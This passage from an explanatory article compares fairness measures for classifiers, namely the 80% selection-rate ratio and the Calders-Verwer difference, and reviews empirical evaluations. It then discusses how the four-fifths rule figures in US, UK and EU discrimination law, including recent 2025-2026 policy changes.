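Cancelling the 4/9 on each side leaves 5b ≥ 4a, or b ≥ 0.8a. A 90% rule would use weights of 9/19 and 10/19. The CV difference is slightly easier to tune because its weights are equal whatever limit the developer chooses.

They then work out the most accurate classifier for a given trade-off. It selects a person if

P(deserving) > t + λ × (P(group A) − k).

Both probabilities are estimated from the person's other characteristics. The ordinary threshold is t, λ controls how much weight fairness gets, and k is a constant that depends on the measure and the group sizes. If the classifier knows everyone's group, this gives one threshold for each group, as in the company example. If it doesn't, people whose records resemble those of group A face a higher threshold, whichever group they belong to. A woman in a mostly male occupation could therefore face nearly the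 same threshold as a man.

The formula also helps explain why fairness reduces accuracy more in some data than in others. If the characteristics that predict who deserves selection are only weakly related to group membership, the extra term changes few decisions. Menon and Williamson found that a classifier built from two separate logistic regressions, one for each probability, was competitive with the covariance method on German credit data and made fewer errors under strict limits.

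*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) still uses this approach. It expresses parity as limits on costs, with two limits for each combination of group and outcome, and meets them by adjusting the output of an existing classifier.

### How closely the measures agreed in tests

*Fairness Constraints* repeated its main experiments in an appendix, using the CV difference instead of prule, and found very similar trade-offs with accuracy. As the covariance limit became stricter, the difference fell and prule rose on both data sets. This is evidence that the measures often improve together, but each comparison follows one series of classifiers on one data set, so it doesn't show that the two measures would rank different systems the same way.

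It also does not show that limits on the two measures are interchangeable. In the bank data, classifiers approached parity by lowering the favoured age group's rate. That rate would have to fall from its original 33.9% to 20.1% to meet the 0.1 cutoff for the Calders-Verwer difference, and prule would then be only 0.50. Meeting the 80%-rule would require a further fall to 12.7%.

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) ran a broader comparison on five data sets. They tested four fairness methods, including two-naive-Bayes and the covariance constraint, alongside ordinary classifiers. They split each data set at random ten times, using two-thirds of the records for training and the rest for testing.

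The measures fell into two main clusters, one with the ratio and the difference and the other with most measures based on error rates. Friedler and colleagues therefore recommend reporting either the ratio or the difference, together with error rates for each group. Their versions differ slightly from prule and the CV difference. Their ratio always has the privileged group's rate in the denominator, and their other measure is 1 minus the signed difference. If the selection rates are 40% for the privileged group and 30% for the other group, the two measures are 0.75 and 0.90, where 1 is parity.

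A strong correlation between the two measures may not hold when selection rates differ widely. The chart of the correlations covers two pairings of a data set with an algorithm, each with various settings and splits. Within one data set, the overall selection rate may not change much, and the two measures then tend to move together. An employer comparing a job that selects 2% of applicants with one that selects 60% can't assume that they will.

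No method was best on every data set, and a single method's results often changed a lot from one split to another. For reducing the gap between men and women in the Adult data, the covariance method offered perhaps the best average balance of accuracy and fairness, but its ratio varied widely between splits. Some of this variation is sampling error. The smallest data set, from a dispute over firefighters' promotions, has 118 people, so each test used only about 39. Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting results for several splits, because a single split can make a method look much better or worse than it is.

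### Eight evaluations in 2026

Those experiments mostly used the same few data sets. Narla tested one widely available method, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, more broadly, in eight evaluations based on seven data sources. ThresholdOptimizer sets the separate group thresholds described earlier. Narla applied it to two or three models in each evaluation, 21 in total. This table gives the results for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, when the aim was equal selection rates.

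| Evaluation | Groups | CV difference before | CV difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Race | 85.7 points | 57.1 points |
| Bar exam, first version | Race | 35.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Bar exam, second version | Race | 34.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Income (Folktables) | Race | 30.2 points | 37.3 points |
| School mathematics | Sex | 23.7 points | 21.5 points |
| Healthcare use | Race | 9.2 points | 1.3 points |
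| Consumer loans | Income | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Agricultural loans | Business type | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |

The method reduced the difference in 9 of the 14 cases where the difference began above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 5 points. After the adjustment, 9 of the 21 models still had a difference above 10 points.

Some of the failures came from how Narla measured them. With more than two groups, the CV difference here is the gap between the highest and lowest rates, so one tiny group can determine it. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the difference for gradient boosting fell from 36.1 to 20.0 points on the COMPAS data and from 30.2 to 7.8 on the income data. All six models for these two data sets now improved. Leaving out these groups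 makes the method look better, but the results then give almost no information about the smallest groups.

Other failures came from choosing thresholds on the model's training records. A random forest can fit these records almost perfectly, so its scores for the people in them are a poor guide to its scores for anyone else. In the mathematics data, the adjustment increased the random forest's difference from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When thresholds were chosen on separate records, the difference fell to 0.7 points. In the healthcare data, the difference rose to 25.3 points with thresholds chosen on the training records and fell to 3.7 with thresholds chosen on separate records.

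These checks do not remove the harm in the agricultural data, where the groups were almost equal before the adjustment. The adjustment brought the ratios in both sets of loan data close to 1 by flagging far more borrowers in every group. Only 5% of the agricultural businesses defaulted, but the adjusted model predicted default for at least 16% of every type of business.

The accuracy lost to achieve parity also varied between models. On the second version of the bar exam data, all three models reduced the difference by 96% or 97%. Gradient boosting lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy and logistic regression lost 14.8, but the random forest lost only 1.0. On the COMPAS and income data, no model lost more than 3.5 points.

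The fairness constraint may not have caused all of these drawbacks or the full rise in default predictions. The original models used the software's preset threshold, whereas ThresholdOptimizer also optimized for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the group that defaults and the group that repays. When few people default, optimizing for balanced accuracy can by itself greatly increase the number of predicted defaults. Narla acknowledges the problem but did not separate the two effects by testing thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint. A developer could run that test before attributing the changes to the constraint.

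## What a ratio below four-fifths proves in law

In US employment law, a ratio below four-fifths can help a claimant with the first of the three steps of a disparate impact case, which is to show that a practice causes a disparity. The ratio can't show whether the practice is justified. A ratio above four-fifths doesn't protect the employer, so training a classifier to meet the 80%-rule doesn't guarantee that it is lawful.

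### One indicator among several

The federal agencies wrote the rule to help them decide which employers to investigate, not to settle individual complaints. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Justice O'Connor noted that critics had attacked the rule on technical grounds and that it was no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. Federal appeals courts have mostly agreed with her. Raghavan and Kim cite cases in which a low ratio was enough for the first step, others in which it was not enough because the samples were small, and others in which employers with ratios above four-fifths still had to defend themselves.

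Courts usually first ask whether chance could explain the gap. In 1977, the Supreme Court suggested that chance is a doubtful explanation for a gap of more than two or three standard deviations (a z of more than 2 or 3). Some courts also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice, and may use the four-fifths ratio to judge that.

A low ratio can fail a significance test even when the numbers are not tiny. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both firms have a ratio of 0.67, but Raghavan and Kim consider the disparity clearly more meaningful at the larger firm. Even there z is 1.6, so a court that insisted on significance at the 5% level would not find a disparity at either firm.

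In *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), the city had planned a pass mark of 70 on a written test for promotion to police lieutenant, but lowered it to 66 because 70 would have violated the four-fifths rule. The federal appeals court still found adverse impact based on other statistics. Because the city had chosen 66 to satisfy the ratio, it had no job-related reason for the cutoff and could not show that this score separated qualified candidates from unqualified ones.

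### Connecticut v. Teal

An employer's selection process may have a low ratio at one stage and a high one at the end. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written exam, then chose among those who passed using what the Supreme Court said could be called an affirmative action programme.

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate / white rate |
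|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Four Black employees who had already been working provisionally as supervisors failed the exam and sued. The state replied that its final results favoured Black candidates. The federal guidelines partly supported the state, because the agencies usually examined separate stages only if the whole process had an adverse impact.

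The Court ruled for the employees by five votes to four. Justice Brennan reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer can't make up for an unjustified barrier to some Black employees by treating others well. The agencies' policy governed only how they used their own resources. In dissent, Justice Powell argued that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so it makes little sense to measure harm to a group and then ignore how the group fared overall. He also feared that employers would give up tests or adopt quotas.

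Both sides had reasonable arguments, but the majority's rule matters more for hiring software. When a program with a ratio of 0.68 rejects applicants before any person sees them, those applicants still have a claim even if a recruiter later restores the balance. The law is less clear if the program only gives recruiters a score to weigh with other information, because the claimant may then be able to challenge the process as a whole.

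### Ricci v. DeStefano

An employer can break the law by correcting a low ratio at once. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters exams for promotion to captain and lieutenant. The 118 results make up the firefighters' data set mentioned in the previous section.

| Exam | Group | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | White | 16 of 25 | 64% | | |
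| Captain | Black | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Lieutenant | White | 25 of 43 | 58.1% | | |
| Lieutenant | Black | 6 of 19 | 31.6% | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 3 of 15 | 20% | 0.34 | 2.5 |

All four ratios are far below 0.8, though only the gap between white and Hispanic candidates for lieutenant is significant by the z-test. Because the city promoted from the top of the list, no Black candidate could have filled any of the vacant posts. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued for disparate treatment.

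The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters in 2009, again by five votes to four. Nobody disputed that the results were enough for the first step of a disparate impact case. But Justice Kennedy wrote that an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose such a case before it acts on the basis of race to avoid one. The city lacked that basis because the exams were job related and it had no good evidence of an equally valid alternative with less impact.

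A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate a test, but it does not by itself permit an employer to discard the results. The Court added that before giving a test, employers may still consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. How this applies to classifiers is unsettled. Adjusting a model before anyone applies looks like designing a test, but setting different thresholds for different races after scoring the applicants looks more like what New Haven did.

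Raghavan and Kim report that this legal worry has limited the use of techniques that take a person's demographic group as an input. Methods that use group membership only during training, such as the covariance constraint in the previous section, may avoid the problem, but they had not been widely adopted either.

### How software took the ratio for the law

Computer scientists turned the agencies' rule of thumb for hiring into a definition of disparate impact that covers any decision with a good and a bad outcome. Watkins and Chen object that this definition omits almost everything lawyers argue about, including the choice of comparison population, the cause of the gap and the employer's reasons. Six of the seven toolkits they examined suggested an 80% threshold. One commercial tool applied it to mortgages, though the main fair-lending regulations don't mention the four-fifths rule. Users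 of Aequitas, another toolkit, were told that an audit would "pass" if the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.25.

They are concerned by the toolkits' popularity, since people had downloaded the four open-source ones more than 600,000 times by February 2022. However, more than half of those downloads were of Fairlearn, which didn't suggest a threshold. Download counts also don't measure how many users mistook the ratio for a legal test. The evidence that the software encouraged this mistake is much stronger than the evidence of how often users made it.

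Watkins and Chen also go too far when they write that the rule is used only by regulators and only outside court. Decisions collected by Raghavan and Kim show that judges have sometimes accepted a low ratio as enough for the first step of a disparate impact case. The toolkits' error was to treat this one piece of evidence as enough to decide the whole case.

### When the test becomes the target

Courts use the ratio to judge past decisions, but developers can train a model to meet it. Raghavan and Kim argue that this changes what a good ratio means. In a lawsuit, a ratio near 1 is some evidence that a practice did not disadvantage a group. If a developer searched for a model with that ratio, the ratio may show only that the search succeeded.

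Many companies that sell hiring software reportedly build a model, compare the groups' selection rates, and remove the inputs that contribute most to any significant gap. They then rebuild the model and repeat the process until the model passes. This may be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination, but it makes it hard for a rejected applicant to complete the first step of a lawsuit.

Industrial psychologists have long checked tests for adverse impact before using them too. But according to Raghavan and Kim, a psychologist weighs the disparity against the test's validity and tries to understand where the disparity comes from, while an automated search applies a trade-off the developer fixed in advance. The developer may never learn which other models were available, or that the chosen one relies heavily on something undesirable, such as where people went to school.

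The result also depends on the test data. Suppose a model selects 40% of group A and 120 of 400 people in group B, a ratio of 0.75 and a difference of 10 points. If the developer adds 50 well-qualified people from group B to the test data and the model selects 45 of them, group B's rate rises to 165/450, or 36.7%. The ratio is now 0.92 and the difference is 3.3 points, but the model has not changed and will make the same decisions about real applicants.

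The ratio can change without anyone being dishonest. A model that passes the four-fifths test with applicants in New York may fail it in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. When software searches a database and recommends ten people to a recruiter, it is unclear who counts as an applicant. The company could compare the ten with everyone in the database, with people in the same industry, or only with people who have suitable qualifications, and each choice may give a different ratio.

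Raghavan and Kim would therefore keep comparisons of selection rates in audits, but would have auditors also check how accurately the model predicts, whether it is less accurate for some groups, and whether the same score means the same thing in each group. Developers can run these checks before releasing a model because their data include outcomes, such as how long past employees stayed. Raghavan and Kim also argue that passing an audit should not give a company legal immunity, because companies would then have a strong incentive to choose whatever data produced a pass.

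### The case for a cheap first screen

Eleanor Holmes Norton, who chaired the EEOC when it adopted the guidelines, faced as many as 80,000 investigations a year, according to Watkins and Chen. Her staff needed a way to choose among them without a statistician, and the four-fifths rule requires only counts and a division.

That reason has weakened, since Fisher's exact test is now easy to run on any laptop. But a significance test can't replace the ratio well in very large samples, where almost every gap is statistically significant. An agency that can investigate only a few employers still needs to measure how large the gap is, and a crude screen does limited harm if investigators treat its result as a reason to ask questions.

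Raghavan and Kim emphasise another advantage of selection rates, which is that they do not depend on past records that may be biased. Comparing selection rates can also prompt developers to look for another model. Recent research suggests that several models are often about equally accurate but produce larger or smaller gaps between groups' selection rates.

These replies defend the ratio as a place to start. They do not defend training a model to score 0.81 and stopping there.

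### Which criticisms apply to the CV difference

Most of these criticisms apply equally to the CV difference. Like the ratio, it ignores whether decisions are correct, so a model that selects people at random will tend to do well on both measures. Both also depend on the same test data and choice of applicants, and developers can manipulate them in the same ways. In *Isabel*, reporting the difference instead of the ratio would not have helped the city, because the problem was its reason for choosing the cutoff.

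Raghavan and Kim object that the ratio is more likely to flag an employer that hires few of its applicants, even if the gap in selection rates is tiny. The CV difference, by contrast, can miss a severe disparity when few people are selected.

The criticism that a threshold seems to have more legal authority than it does applies mainly to the ratio, because people are unlikely to mistake the 0.1 cutoff for the difference for a statute. That cutoff has even less legal backing than the 80% figure, which comes from a federal guideline.

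### The federal government turns against disparate impact

That guideline is now losing its official support. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability as far as possible and told federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. It also directed the attorney general and the EEOC's chair to review pending Title VII cases that relied on disparate impact, but an executive order cannot amend Title VII itself.

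In December 2025, the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The housing department proposed withdrawing its own disparate impact rules in January 2026 (Lehman, 2026, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*). Withdrawing them would leave courts to decide, without agency rules, when disparate impact claims can succeed under the Fair Housing Act.

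On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued the most direct attack on the Uniform Guidelines. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions were unconstitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, had asked the office to address the question.

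The argument runs as follows. Nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another. If an employer can be liable for the effect alone, it has a reason to adjust its decisions by race until the numbers look safe. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and therefore also forbids it to push employers into doing so. To avoid striking down the statute, the Office of Legal Counsel reads it as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and would impose three limits:

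1. **Business necessity:** An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements count as job related unless shown otherwise.
2. **Causation:** The claimant must identify a specific practice and prove that it caused the disparity, and must plausibly allege this from the start of the case.
3. **Alternatives:** The claimant must prove that another available practice would serve the employer equally well, including on cost, with less disparate impact.

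On this reading, a ratio below four-fifths would prove much less. A claimant with a ratio of 0.5 would still lose if the employer had a plausible reason for its test and no equally good test existed. The office still accepts that statistics can help to prove intentional discrimination, so a low ratio would remain relevant evidence in those cases.

### How strong is the argument?

The worry about incentives is reasonable, and New Haven did act on race because it feared a lawsuit. But New Haven lost in *Ricci*, and that decision already makes it risky for an employer to change results by race merely because a ratio is low. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges the outcome and replies that employers face the pressure even where they would not be liable.

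The four-fifths rule arguably reduces that pressure. Employers who had to justify every gap would have a reason to aim for exact parity, but under this rule of thumb they usually don't have to justify a gap if the ratio is above 0.8. The office's detailed objections are to the guidelines' validation requirements, which include 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study, and to the EEOC's separate guidelines on affirmative action.

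Its reading of the statute is harder to defend. Under the 1991 Act, a claimant must identify an alternative only if the employer has justified its practice. Requiring an alternative in every case would largely remove the claimant's chance of winning at the second step. Presuming that common tests are job related would also shift some of the burden back to claimants, and Congress passed the 1991 Act partly to put that burden on employers.

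*Griggs* is also hard to reconcile with the Office of Legal Counsel's position, because Duke Power lost over a diploma requirement and aptitude tests, which the office would now presume to be valid. The office responds that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the company's history of segregation and the timing of its tests. That is a fair account of the facts, but the Supreme Court expressly held that good intent would not make such a practice lawful.

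Judges don't have to follow the opinion. They also don't have to defer to the EEOC's older view, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means.

### The guidelines in December 2026

The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, with effect from January 2027. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) noted in July that such dates are only estimates and that the rule had not yet been published. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has since sent the rescission to the White House for review. The agency appears not to have published a final rule by December 5, 2026, so the guidelines remain in place.

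A separate proposal would end the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity. This could matter more in practice than the loss of the four-fifths rule, because a claimant needs the counts in those records to calculate a ratio, whether or not a federal guideline exists.

The EEOC has already withdrawn related guidance. It rescinded its affirmative action guidelines in July, and by October it had voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The Office of Personnel Management, which replaced one of the four agencies that adopted the Uniform Guidelines, has removed them from federal hiring rules. An EEOC decision to rescind the Uniform Guidelines would not bind the other agencies.

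None of this repeals the 1991 statute. Workers can still sue private employers under it, and state and local agencies can enforce their own laws, some of which go further than federal law. New York City, for example, still requires impact ratios for some automated hiring tools. National Law Review points out that if the guidelines disappeared, employers would lose an officially recognised way to show that a test is valid. They would also lose the agencies' assurance about ratios above four-fifths.

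### The case before the Supreme Court

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which concerns admission to selective public middle schools in Maryland. The case arises under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not Title VII, so the claimant must prove intentional discrimination. The question is whether a group that challenges a neutral admissions policy must also show that it suffered "an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool".

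The dispute is about which numbers to compare. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the Association for Education Fairness argues that the school board changed its criteria to reduce the number of Asian American students. At one school, their share of invited students fell from 45.6% to 31.5% after the first change. The board later adopted a lottery for students whose test scores were high enough relative to those at similar schools. The lower courts dismissed the challenge to the lottery because Asian American students' share of those admitted was not below their share of applicants.

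That benchmark can also be written as a selection-rate ratio. A group's share of the people selected, divided by its share of the applicants, equals its selection rate divided by the overall rate. In the company with 1,000 applicants, group B made up 40% of applicants and 33.3% of those selected. Dividing 33.3 by 40 gives 0.83, the same as dividing group B's 30% selection rate by the overall rate of 36%.

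The association prefers to compare results before and after the change, which can conflict with the lower courts' test. If Asian American students had been 30% of applicants at the school above, a fall from 45.6% to 31.5% of invitations would have left them slightly over-represented. The lower courts' test would find no disparate impact, though the group had lost almost a third of its share of invitations.

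Somin (2026) argues in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* that the applicant-pool test would permit deliberate discrimination against any group that does well enough to stay above the benchmark. Somin's wife represented the challengers in an earlier case on the same issue. The objection seems sound if there is good evidence of intent, because a policy can be designed to hurt a group that still does better than average. But a fall in a group's share does not by itself show intent, since any change to admissions will reduce some group's share.

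The two sides' main briefs are due on December 10, 2026 and January 19, 2027, so the justices will not decide the case soon. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the decision could affect employment law, but it may not, because the justices can answer the question without deciding whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional.

### Particular disadvantage in the UK and the EU

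British and EU law use the term "indirect discrimination" for a similar idea. Neither has a four-fifths rule, so courts have had to decide how large a gap is enough. The best-known case on this question is *R v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour-Smith*. In 1985, the British government began requiring employees to work for two years, instead of one, before they could claim unfair dismissal. Two women who lost their jobs in 1991 argued that the change discriminated against women, who tended to have shorter service.

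| Year | Men who qualified | Women who qualified | Difference | Ratio (qualified) | Ratio (not qualified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 points | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 1991 | 74.5% | 67.4% | 7.1 points | 0.90 | 0.78 |

In 1999, the European Court of Justice asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet the requirement. This wording could refer to a ratio or a difference, and the court set no threshold for either. It said the 1985 figures did not appear to show a considerable gap, but a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period.

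The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied that test in 2000. Lord Nicholls noted that, in proportion to their numbers in the workforce, about ten men qualified for every nine women. A majority held that a gap of this size, lasting for years across the whole country, was enough to require justification. The government still won, because the judges accepted that it had reasonably expected the longer period to encourage employers to hire.

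The two-year requirement would have passed the four-fifths rule if the rule were applied to the share of people who qualified, but failed if it were applied to the share who did not. The British judges instead gave weight to how long the gap had lasted and how many people it covered, which neither prule nor the CV difference measures.

Later EU and British legislation applies to practices that put a group at a "particular disadvantage", again without a numerical threshold. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a promotion test that ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, for reasons nobody knew. The court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap, though the employer could still try to justify the test. It also stressed that a finding of indirect discrimination need not mean the employer had bad motives. The US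 Justice Department, by contrast, would now use such statistics mainly to look for a hidden motive.
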